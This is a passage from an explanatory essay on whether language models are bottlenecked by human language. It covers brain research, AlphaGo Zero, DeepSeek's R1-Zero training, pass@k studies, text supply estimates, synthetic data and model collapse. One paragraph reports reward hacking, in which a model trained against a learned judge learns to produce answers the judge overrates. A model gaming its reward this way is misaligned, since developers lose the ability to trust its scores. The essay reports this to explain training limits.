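*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) summarises some of the evidence, which comes from brain scans. A set of connected areas, usually in the left half of the brain, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, work out what a computer program does, or think about someone else's state of mind. Other evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to speak or understand language. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems,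 reason about cause and effect, and cope with complicated social situations.

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of skill with language. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. They thought the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but uneven functional competence. Grammar was already good in models about the size of GPT-2 and improved little in larger ones. Functional skills had improved less reliably as models grew, and developers had turned to human ratings and outside tools to improve them.

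Benjamin Riley draws a much stronger conclusion in an essay for The Verge, quoted in Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*. He argues that human thinking is largely independent of language, so there is little reason to expect better models of language to match or surpass human intelligence. Riley thinks such a system can remix what people know but will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded in our data".

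The brain evidence doesn't support this conclusion. People with aphasia show that a person can think without language, but Riley needs to show that a system can't learn to think by training on language. A person who has lost language can still add because other parts of the brain do the adding. A language model starts with no separate part for arithmetic, but its training rewards it for predicting "95" after "36 + 59 =" just as it rewards correct grammar. Haiku learned its two-part method of addition as a result. How the brain divides its work is therefore weak evidence about what a different kind of network can learn to compute.

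Mahowald and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions from the evidence than Riley does. They warn against assuming that anything good with language must be good at thinking, but they also say that people can express a great deal of common sense and scientific knowledge in language, which a model can then learn from text. In their view, the limit on functional competence depends on how much information text contains and how well a model can use it.

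They also suggested that a humanlike model might need separate mechanisms for language and for other kinds of thinking. The J-space experiments showed a rough division of this sort, since removing the J-space left fluent writing intact but almost eliminated multi-step reasoning. However, the J-space is the part of the model's activity that is linked to words. Models may therefore depend on words for reasoning more than people do, even though most of their internal activity isn't linked to words.

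Hao and colleagues cite the same brain research as a reason to build Coconut. They argue that if people's language areas are mostly inactive during reasoning, a model might also do better if it reasoned without words and used language only to report the result.

### Language as a help to thought

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks language models are evidence for the opposite view, that language is a powerful aid to thinking. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he argues that the only AI systems good at reasoning across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Systems trained on other data can recognise faces or play board games, but they can't combine what they know about objects, people and numbers to draw a new conclusion. GPT-4 could do this at least fairly well, for example when Rothschild asked it what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short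 leg.

Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most details and keeps the ones people care about. Thirty seconds of a very low-quality video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that predicts video must consider a huge number of possible continuations, most of which differ in ways that don't matter. Predicting text involves far fewer, so a system can do much more with the same computing power. LeCun used a similar comparison of bytes to argue that text contains too little information, but Rothschild thinks models can learn to reason from text because it contains so little.

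In a note added in May 2026, Rothschild says that reasoning models support his basic argument, and that newer world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 would need discussing but probably wouldn't change it. Reasoning models do fit his argument well, since they improved by writing more words before answering. But they also improved because writing gave them more computation, and LOTUS shows that a small model can get nearly the same benefit without writing the words.

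Rothschild's argument has another weakness. Text is a compact way to describe the world, but people have also used it to record most of their conclusions and many of their arguments. Language models might reason well because language is a good medium for thought, or because their training data contains so much human reasoning. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model on an equally rich record of human knowledge in a form other than language, and no such record exists.

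Rothschild says the success of language models makes it plausible that language evolved partly to help with thought, but he leaves open how far language shapes human abilities. His view of AI is compatible with the brain evidence, because even if language evolved only for communication, what people communicated could be enough to teach a network to reason.

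## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that text did not supply

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its own successful attempts, so it isn't obvious that this can teach the model anything it couldn't already do. It clearly did for programs that play the board game Go, but since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether it does for language models.

### Learning Go without people

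The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had first learned to predict human moves. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero and gave it the rules but no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the earlier version 100 games to 0. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

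AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position, gives each move a probability, and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to simulate 1,600 lines of play, most of them starting with moves that seem promising. The move this search finds is usually much better than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to propose that better move without searching, and to predict the game's actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the program keeps producing better examples to train on.

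Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games, and tested both networks on games between professionals. The human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. It discovered on its own many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored some that were previously unknown. A player that is better than people must sometimes choose different moves, so predicting theirs perfectly would have suggested that AlphaGo Zero was no stronger than they were.

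Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but their table shows a smaller prediction error for AlphaGo Zero (0.177) than for the other network (0.207).

These results leave open whether human data does lasting harm. Another version, AlphaGo Master, started from human games and then trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but Master also relied on hand-designed features, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the human games. For language models, Master's record against professionals may matter more than its loss to AlphaGo Zero, because Master started by imitating people and still became far better than they are.

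The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), thought AlphaGo Zero suggested that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. DeepMind soon applied the approach to two more board games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

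All three games have two advantages that most work lacks. The rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so a program can simulate the game perfectly and easily try millions of lines of play. The rules also determine who won. A lawyer deciding whether to settle a case can't replay the trial a thousand times, and may never find out whether the other choice would have been better.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

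Mathematics and programming resemble games more than most subjects do, because a program can check the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-documented early attempt to exploit this with R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they started with a base model and didn't show it any worked solutions first, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried.

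The model made 16 attempts at each question. It had to write its reasoning before its answer, but it could reason however it liked. A program then checked the answers. To decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt, training compares its reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

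DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Using the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its reasoning and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often as it reconsidered steps. Nothing in the reward directly encouraged these habits, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such behavior as arising spontaneously from the training. But the habits could still have come from the text the model had already learned from, which contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes.

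### The case that the ability was already there

Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model answered AIME problems correctly in 15.6% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning might therefore have made it more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on other models, most with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

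They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test. With one attempt at each, it solves 2% of them. With 256 attempts, it solves

1 − 0.98^256 ≈ 99.4%

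Now suppose training produces a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 70% whether it gets one attempt or 256. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

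| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

A comparison of individual problems gave a similar result. With many attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the tokens in the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It predicted them about as well as the tokens in the more typical of its own solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had selected reasoning the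 base model could already produce, and had made some other correct reasoning less likely.

This supports Aschenbrenner's description of models as hobbled, but it counts against his hope that reinforcement learning will take them further. It also suggests that training is not very good at bringing out the abilities models already have. The base model could solve 69.1% of the problems in 256 attempts, but none of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues compared produced a model that solved more than about 28% on the first try.

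### How strong is the evidence?

Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently overtake the trained ones as the number of attempts grows, but their results are more mixed. After 150 training steps, models trained with three of the six algorithms narrowly beat the base model on the 821 problems, two of them by only 0.1 points. On an easier test, MATH500, all six trained models were ahead with 256 attempts, by up to 1.2 points. The base models had their largest leads on other tests, such as about 9 points for a 32-billion-parameter model on a test called Minerva. The results are good evidence that this kind of training does little to expand the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence that it narrows that range is weaker and depends more on the test and on how long the training lasts.

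Guessing is another problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer to a given problem with probability

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the AIME, they found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge from the base model, and for four of the six from the trained model. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

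It is hard to judge whether a chain of thought is correct. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four items on a list. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, starts again twice, and arrives at 73, the right answer. But it makes two arithmetic mistakes on the way. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other.

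This example supports Yue and colleagues in one respect, because a base model checked its own work before any reinforcement learning. It also shows that a correct answer can overstate a model's ability. A training program that checked only the answer would have rewarded the whole chain, including the mistakes.

The experiments were also small. The 450 steps in the table involved about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the model was much smaller. Yue and colleagues leave open whether far more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, but in their runs, more training worsened the result at 256 attempts.

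### What would count as a new ability?

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it has some chance of producing any text. With enough attempts, even a program that chose tokens at random would write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a developer to run.

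A useful definition of an ability has to limit the number of attempts. If any nonzero chance of success counted, reinforcement learning could never add an ability. AlphaGo Zero's network gave every legal move some probability before its first game, so by that standard it could already beat Lee Sedol, even though it would have needed more attempts than there are atoms in the universe.

A reasonable test would give the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts, fixed in advance, and look for problems that only the trained model can solve. The problems shouldn't appear in the training data, and someone should check that the reasoning is valid. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, comparing models at the same large number of attempts, and argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities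 beyond those of its base. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder.

A simple calculation shows why the order might matter. Suppose that a problem takes 30 steps in a row and that the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is

0.5^30 ≈ 1 in a billion

Training directly on such problems would be useless, because all 16 attempts would fail almost every time. On problems that take only five of these steps, the model succeeds about 3% of the time, so it has about a 40% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Training can reinforce that success. If practice on short problems eventually raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance of solving the 30-step problem becomes

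0.95^30 ≈ 21%

The model now regularly solves a problem that it would practically never have solved before, even though it has learned no new kind of step. A critic could say that everything was already there, but the same could be said of much of what people call learning. For example, a pianist who can play every bar of a sonata at half speed still has to learn to play the whole piece at full speed.

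The calculation assumes that skill gained by training on short problems carries over to long ones, and it may not. Such training also can't help with a problem that needs an idea the base model never produces. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successes are especially rare when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems close to what the model has already learned, mostly from text.

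### Why language may be harder than Go

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning has different results in language models than in Go because there are so many more possible texts than moves to explore. A program can learn Go from scratch, but a language model would never find a reward without the habits it learned in pretraining. Those habits also limit what it learns afterward. Most texts that depart far from them are nonsense and fail, so training discourages such departures in general, including useful ones.

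AlphaGo Zero also had better examples to learn from than R1-Zero did. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, while the complete program, which added search, rated 5,185. The network could therefore learn from moves much better than its own. R1-Zero learned only from its own unaided attempts. The best of 16 attempts is better than the average one, but training cannot reinforce a good idea that the model never tries.

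Yue and colleagues did find one method that clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor. The trained version solved more problems than the original however many attempts each had. The small model could therefore learn much more than reinforcement learning had drawn out of it, but it needed text from a better reasoner, in this case another model.

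Yue and colleagues' wider conclusion, that the base model limits the trained one, also doesn't imply that human writers limit it. We have seen that a model can play better chess than anyone it learned from. If one in 200 of a base model's attempts at a problem is better than anything its human sources would have written, reinforcement learning could make attempts of that quality routine without adding any new ability. The study compared models with each other, so its results leave this possibility open.

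The choice between one attempt and 256 also depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A developer with a reliable checker could run the base model 256 times and keep whatever passes. A user who asks for advice about a contract gets one answer and couldn't tell which of 256 was best, so the trained model's reliability is most of what matters to them.

### Models that set their own problems

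R1-Zero didn't need human solutions, but people still supplied the questions and the correct answers. Several of Yue's collaborators tried to remove these too. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent programming problems and then solve them, and checked its answers by running code in Python.

The model starts by writing a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program to get the output, which gives a problem with a known answer that no person had to write. The model practises on three kinds of problem:

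- It sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it.
- It sees some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

For instance, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If the model has to find an input that produces [1, 3], then [1, 1, 3] is as correct as the original input, and running the program in Python can confirm this.

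A model that invents its own problems might invent only trivial ones, so training also rewards it for setting problems that it solves sometimes but not always. The reward is 1 minus the success rate, or zero if the model never solves the problem. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns nothing. As the model improves, it comes to solve its old problems every time, so it has to set harder ones to keep earning this reward.

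Zhao and colleagues gave the model a single example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding raised its average score across a set of coding and maths tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model of this size that had trained on problems from people scored 48.6%. The Qwen model's maths average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it had practised only on code. Some models trained on human maths problems still scored higher in maths, averaging up to 45.8%.

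"Zero data" describes only this second stage. The base model had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on which base model was used. The same method raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13.2 points, but that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started much lower, by only 3.2. Zhao and colleagues also report scores for single answers rather than pass@k, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at using old ones.

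The method removes one human limit. People could eventually run out of problems hard enough to teach a model anything, but a model that sets its own problems can keep making them harder. However, it can only set problems that Python can check, and Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random outputs to keep the checking simple. This kind of practice may not teach a model to judge whether a bridge design is ugly or an apology is sincere.

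### Work that no program can check

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the kinds of result that training can check automatically, including correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and scores from simulators. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on such checks a "bottleneck of verifiability", because many subjects have no agreed right answer.

One hope is that reasoning learned on checkable problems will carry over to everything else. *Absolute Zero* found that it carried over well from code to maths, but answers in both can be checked. DeepSeek's results for R1 are less encouraging for other kinds of task. Guo and colleagues tested an early version of the model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. This stage raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model responds to ordinary requests,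 rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and its score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

Developers can also train a second model to judge answers. For requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses, and used 66,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. A final stage of training, partly on these scores, raised R1's results from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain may come from learning to produce answers that model judges rate highly, because both tests use a language model as the judge and DeepSeek had collected its comparisons in Arena-Hard's format.

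Guo and colleagues found that they couldn't train against a learned judge for long, because the model eventually finds answers that the judge overrates. This problem is called reward hacking. A judge might slightly prefer confident answers, for example, and after enough training the model sounds certain about everything. DeepSeek therefore used the judge only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. It did not use learned judges for maths and code, because they had proved too easy to exploit in long training runs.

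Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably evaluate, however difficult the task is for people. They consider other tasks, such as writing, an open problem. An arithmetic checker can be right when every person is wrong, so training with it can correct a mistake that all the model's sources share. DeepSeek's judge of everyday answers was a language model that had learned what a good answer looks like mostly from people. Such a judge can still help a model improve, because recognising good writing is easier than producing it. But if people's taste is mistaken in some way, a judge that learned from them will probably reward the same mistake.

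## Whether the supply of human text limits progress

Reinforcement learning depends on a base model already trained on a large amount of text, so a shortage of text could limit both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This shortage is the easiest to quantify of the four possible meanings of "bottlenecked by human language", because researchers can estimate how much text exists and how fast developers are using it.

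### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a revised version, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put the most likely year at 2028, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2026 and 2032.

Their calculation starts with the pages that search engines index. Google's index seems to contain about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

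250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three figures are uncertain, so Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, with a median of 510 trillion. Most of this text is poor, and they think only 10% to 40% of it is worth using once developers have removed the duplicates. But the good text can be used for training more than once, which they treat as having three to five times as much of it. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

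The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens when they wrote, and had been growing 2.4-fold each year. If that continued for four years, the largest would reach

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

in 2028. The date also depends on how large developers make their models. For a fixed amount of computing power, the best results come from training on about 20 tokens per parameter. But small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain", which means making the model smaller and training it on more text. If they raised the number of tokens per parameter fivefold, the stock would run out in 2027, and if they raised it a hundredfold, in 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

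The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 because researchers found better ways to use text. The first version assumed that about half of all high-quality text was books, papers and other curated material. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better still, which raised the estimated stock of usable text fivefold. Research on training repeatedly on the same text raised it further, and better methods could increase it again.

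Epoch doesn't seem to have revised its estimate since 2024. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* reports the same range of dates from Stanford's AI Index. Other estimates are very different. LeCun puts nearly all public text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of Epoch's figure before filtering. If he is right, developers have already reached the limit of the supply of public text.

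### How much text do models train on now?

The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which lists the training sizes developers disclose, gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models, more than twice the 14.8 trillion that Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-V3. The largest total is 45 trillion, for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, but Willison (2026) notes that this includes images, audio and video. Some developers use much less; *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a new model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens.

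Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced a training set of nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. Disclosed sets are smaller, but the largest ones may be secret. OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Astra's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens.

Epoch's central estimate is that the indexed web contains between 50 and 200 trillion tokens of usable text, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would be between a sixth and two-thirds of it. DeepSeek's whole collection has more than 32 trillion tokens, which suggests that the model trained on it only about once. If so, DeepSeek could have trained on the same data again.

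### What repetition buys

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeating training data helps. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

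They fitted a formula to the results. If U is the amount of unique text, and the model reads it R more times after the first, the total is worth about

U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

tokens of fresh text. For several numbers of passes, this gives:

| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| No limit | 16 × U |

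Training a model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it on four times as much text. The gains shrink quickly after about 16 repetitions, and no amount of repetition helps more than having 16 times as much text. The formula behind this limit is optimistic because it leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Some models trained on the same text 44 times began to get worse partway through training.

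Larger models may gain less from repeated text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, re-estimated the benefit with a formula in which it depends on the size of the model and how much fresh text it has. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit implies that unlimited repetition makes a text as useful as fresh text about five times its size for a model with 600 million parameters, but only about two and a half times its size for one with 7 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, because they didn't train any model larger than 600 million parameters. If it holds, Epoch's multiplier of three to five is too high for the largest models, and the text will run out sooner.

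Other researchers have had more success improving what models learn from a fixed amount of text by changing how they train on it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens.

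Repeating the text and enlarging the model led to overfitting. The researchers reduced this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training a single, ever larger model. They estimate that, with both methods, training on 200 million tokens could give results as good as training on about a billion without them. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but the researchers trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's advantage.

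Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will persist with more text. This is also a long extrapolation, because DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 165,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments.

### Text that models write

Models can produce as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of about 36.5 trillion a year. Whether another model can learn anything from such text depends on how developers produce it.

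The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing text, for example by turning a web page into a table or a list of questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, and another in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times as fast. But in their own experiments, at 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases clearly beat plain repetition only for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above 190 million. They expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. These findings may be compatible, because a method can help a model learn faster without raising the limit on what it can learn from a fixed text. Qin and colleagues also used a fairly weak model to write the paraphrases, and a stronger one might have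 helped more.

Developers can also have a model write training text from scratch. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a small coding model, phi-1, partly on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, and it outperformed many much larger models on a standard programming test. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write simple, coherent English from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

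As Rogers argued of synthetic text in general, neither method gives the new model facts that people hadn't already supplied. But the same information can be much easier to learn in a different form. Researchers documented in 2023 that a model trained on "Ann's mother is Joan" often can't identify Joan's daughter. Adding "Joan's daughter is Ann" to the training text helps the model, though a person would learn nothing new from it. For a network with limited computing power, presenting information well can therefore help as much as adding a lot of text.

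Checking a model's answers adds information. Suppose a model writes 16 different answers to a maths problem and gives them equal probability. A program that picks out the right one provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits that the model didn't have, and a new model can train on that answer. Villalobos and colleagues find the best evidence for synthetic data in maths, programming and games, where answers are easy to check, and think it less clear that the benefits extend to ordinary language. The benefits of reinforcement learning are likewise clearest where answers are easy to check.

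### Model collapse

Synthetic text could also do harm. As models write more of the web, later models will learn from that text, whether or not developers want them to. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when this continues for several generations of models.

They took a model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into pieces of 64 tokens and had the model continue each piece for another 64, producing an artificial collection as large as the original. The next model trained on that collection and produced another, and so on.

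The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, which is a loss of about 3.5, since perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. When later models trained on none of the original articles, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher, a loss of about 4.0 to 4.1, and their writing eventually became absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

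Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one page in a thousand is about Basque grammar, and that a model reproduces this proportion perfectly. If it writes a thousand pages, the probability that none of them mentions Basque grammar is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

A model that trains only on those pages can't bring the subject back. More subjects can be lost in each generation, so the collection keeps getting narrower. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in a simple version of this process, every sample eventually becomes the same. Their method of generating text probably sped up the narrowing, because it searched for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. Favouring likely text removes unusual facts from an encyclopaedia, just as favouring likely moves removed the players' individual blunders in the chess experiment.

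The experiment's weakness is that each generation's text replaced most or all of what came before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with a more realistic case in which generated text is added to the original. They trained small models on TinyStories, had each one write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model on either the new text alone or all the text so far. The loss rose with each generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the text accumulated. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain this difference, because models trained on a growing collection of only generated text still got worse, though more slowly.

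They also proved a result for simple linear models. When new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations there is 100 times as much as after the first. When data accumulates, the first generation's share is still there to correct later ones, and generation number i adds only 1/i² as much. The total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error after the first generation.

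This is a good reply to the fear that generated text will inevitably ruin future models, because nobody is going to delete the existing human text. It doesn't show that generated text makes models better. The "original" stories also came from GPT models, and children's stories contain few of the rare facts that collapse destroys. In a similar experiment with face images, accumulation slowed the damage but didn't prevent it, and details such as glasses still tended to vanish.

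Developers still take precautions against model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filters that remove mass-produced and templated web pages for this reason. As models write more of the web, developers will find it harder to get recent human writing to add to older human text.

### After "peak data"

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached "peak data". The Decoder reports that he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said "we have but one internet". *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* reports that he had told Reuters shortly before that the gains from scaling pretraining had levelled off. But press coverage reposted by Low (2024) says he thought existing data could still take AI further.

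OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects that almost all of these models learned from the public web. A great deal of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each contain about a quadrillion tokens. At the rate training sets were growing, using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

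Developers used more of the text they could get and chose it more carefully. DeepSeek more than doubled its training set, emphasizing scientific papers and other long documents, and added records of models carrying out tasks. OpenAI also draws on synthetic data and paid professionals. Developers in general put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

Pretraining was still producing better models in 2026. DeepSeek compared its new base models with an older one, DeepSeek-V3.2, before post-training, which could have hidden a slowdown. The larger new model scored 55.2% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3% for V3.2, and 64.5% on a maths test, compared with 60.5%. The smaller new model has less than half as many parameters as V3.2 but beat it on most of the tests, although it did worse on some maths and programming tests. DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It had also changed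 both the network design and the training data, so the results don't show how much the extra text contributed.

These results show no clear sign that a shortage of text has slowed progress, but a slowdown might be hard to see. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers limited to 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging their models, with gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more computing power, before progress levelled off. Running out of text would therefore reduce the returns on each new model gradually, and improvements from reinforcement learning could hide the decline.

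AI companies could tell whether the supply of human text is limiting their progress, because they know how many different tokens they have, how often their models read each one, how much of the text came from other models, and whether the loss is falling as fast as they predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost none of this for their best models. Outsiders can watch what the companies spend. In 2024 they were paying far more for computing power than for data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect that to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI's payments to professionals may be an early step in that direction, but the company hasn't said how large they are.

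## What models have achieved beyond the human record, and how forecasts fared

A shortage of text matters less if models can produce knowledge that nobody has written down. The best evidence that they can comes from mathematics, where models produced computer-checkable proofs for several famous problems in 2026. It is harder to tell how much people contributed, and whether the models had new ideas or searched for a very long time using old ones.

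### A search that keeps score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models generate modified versions, the second program scores each one, and AlphaEvolve builds on those that score best.

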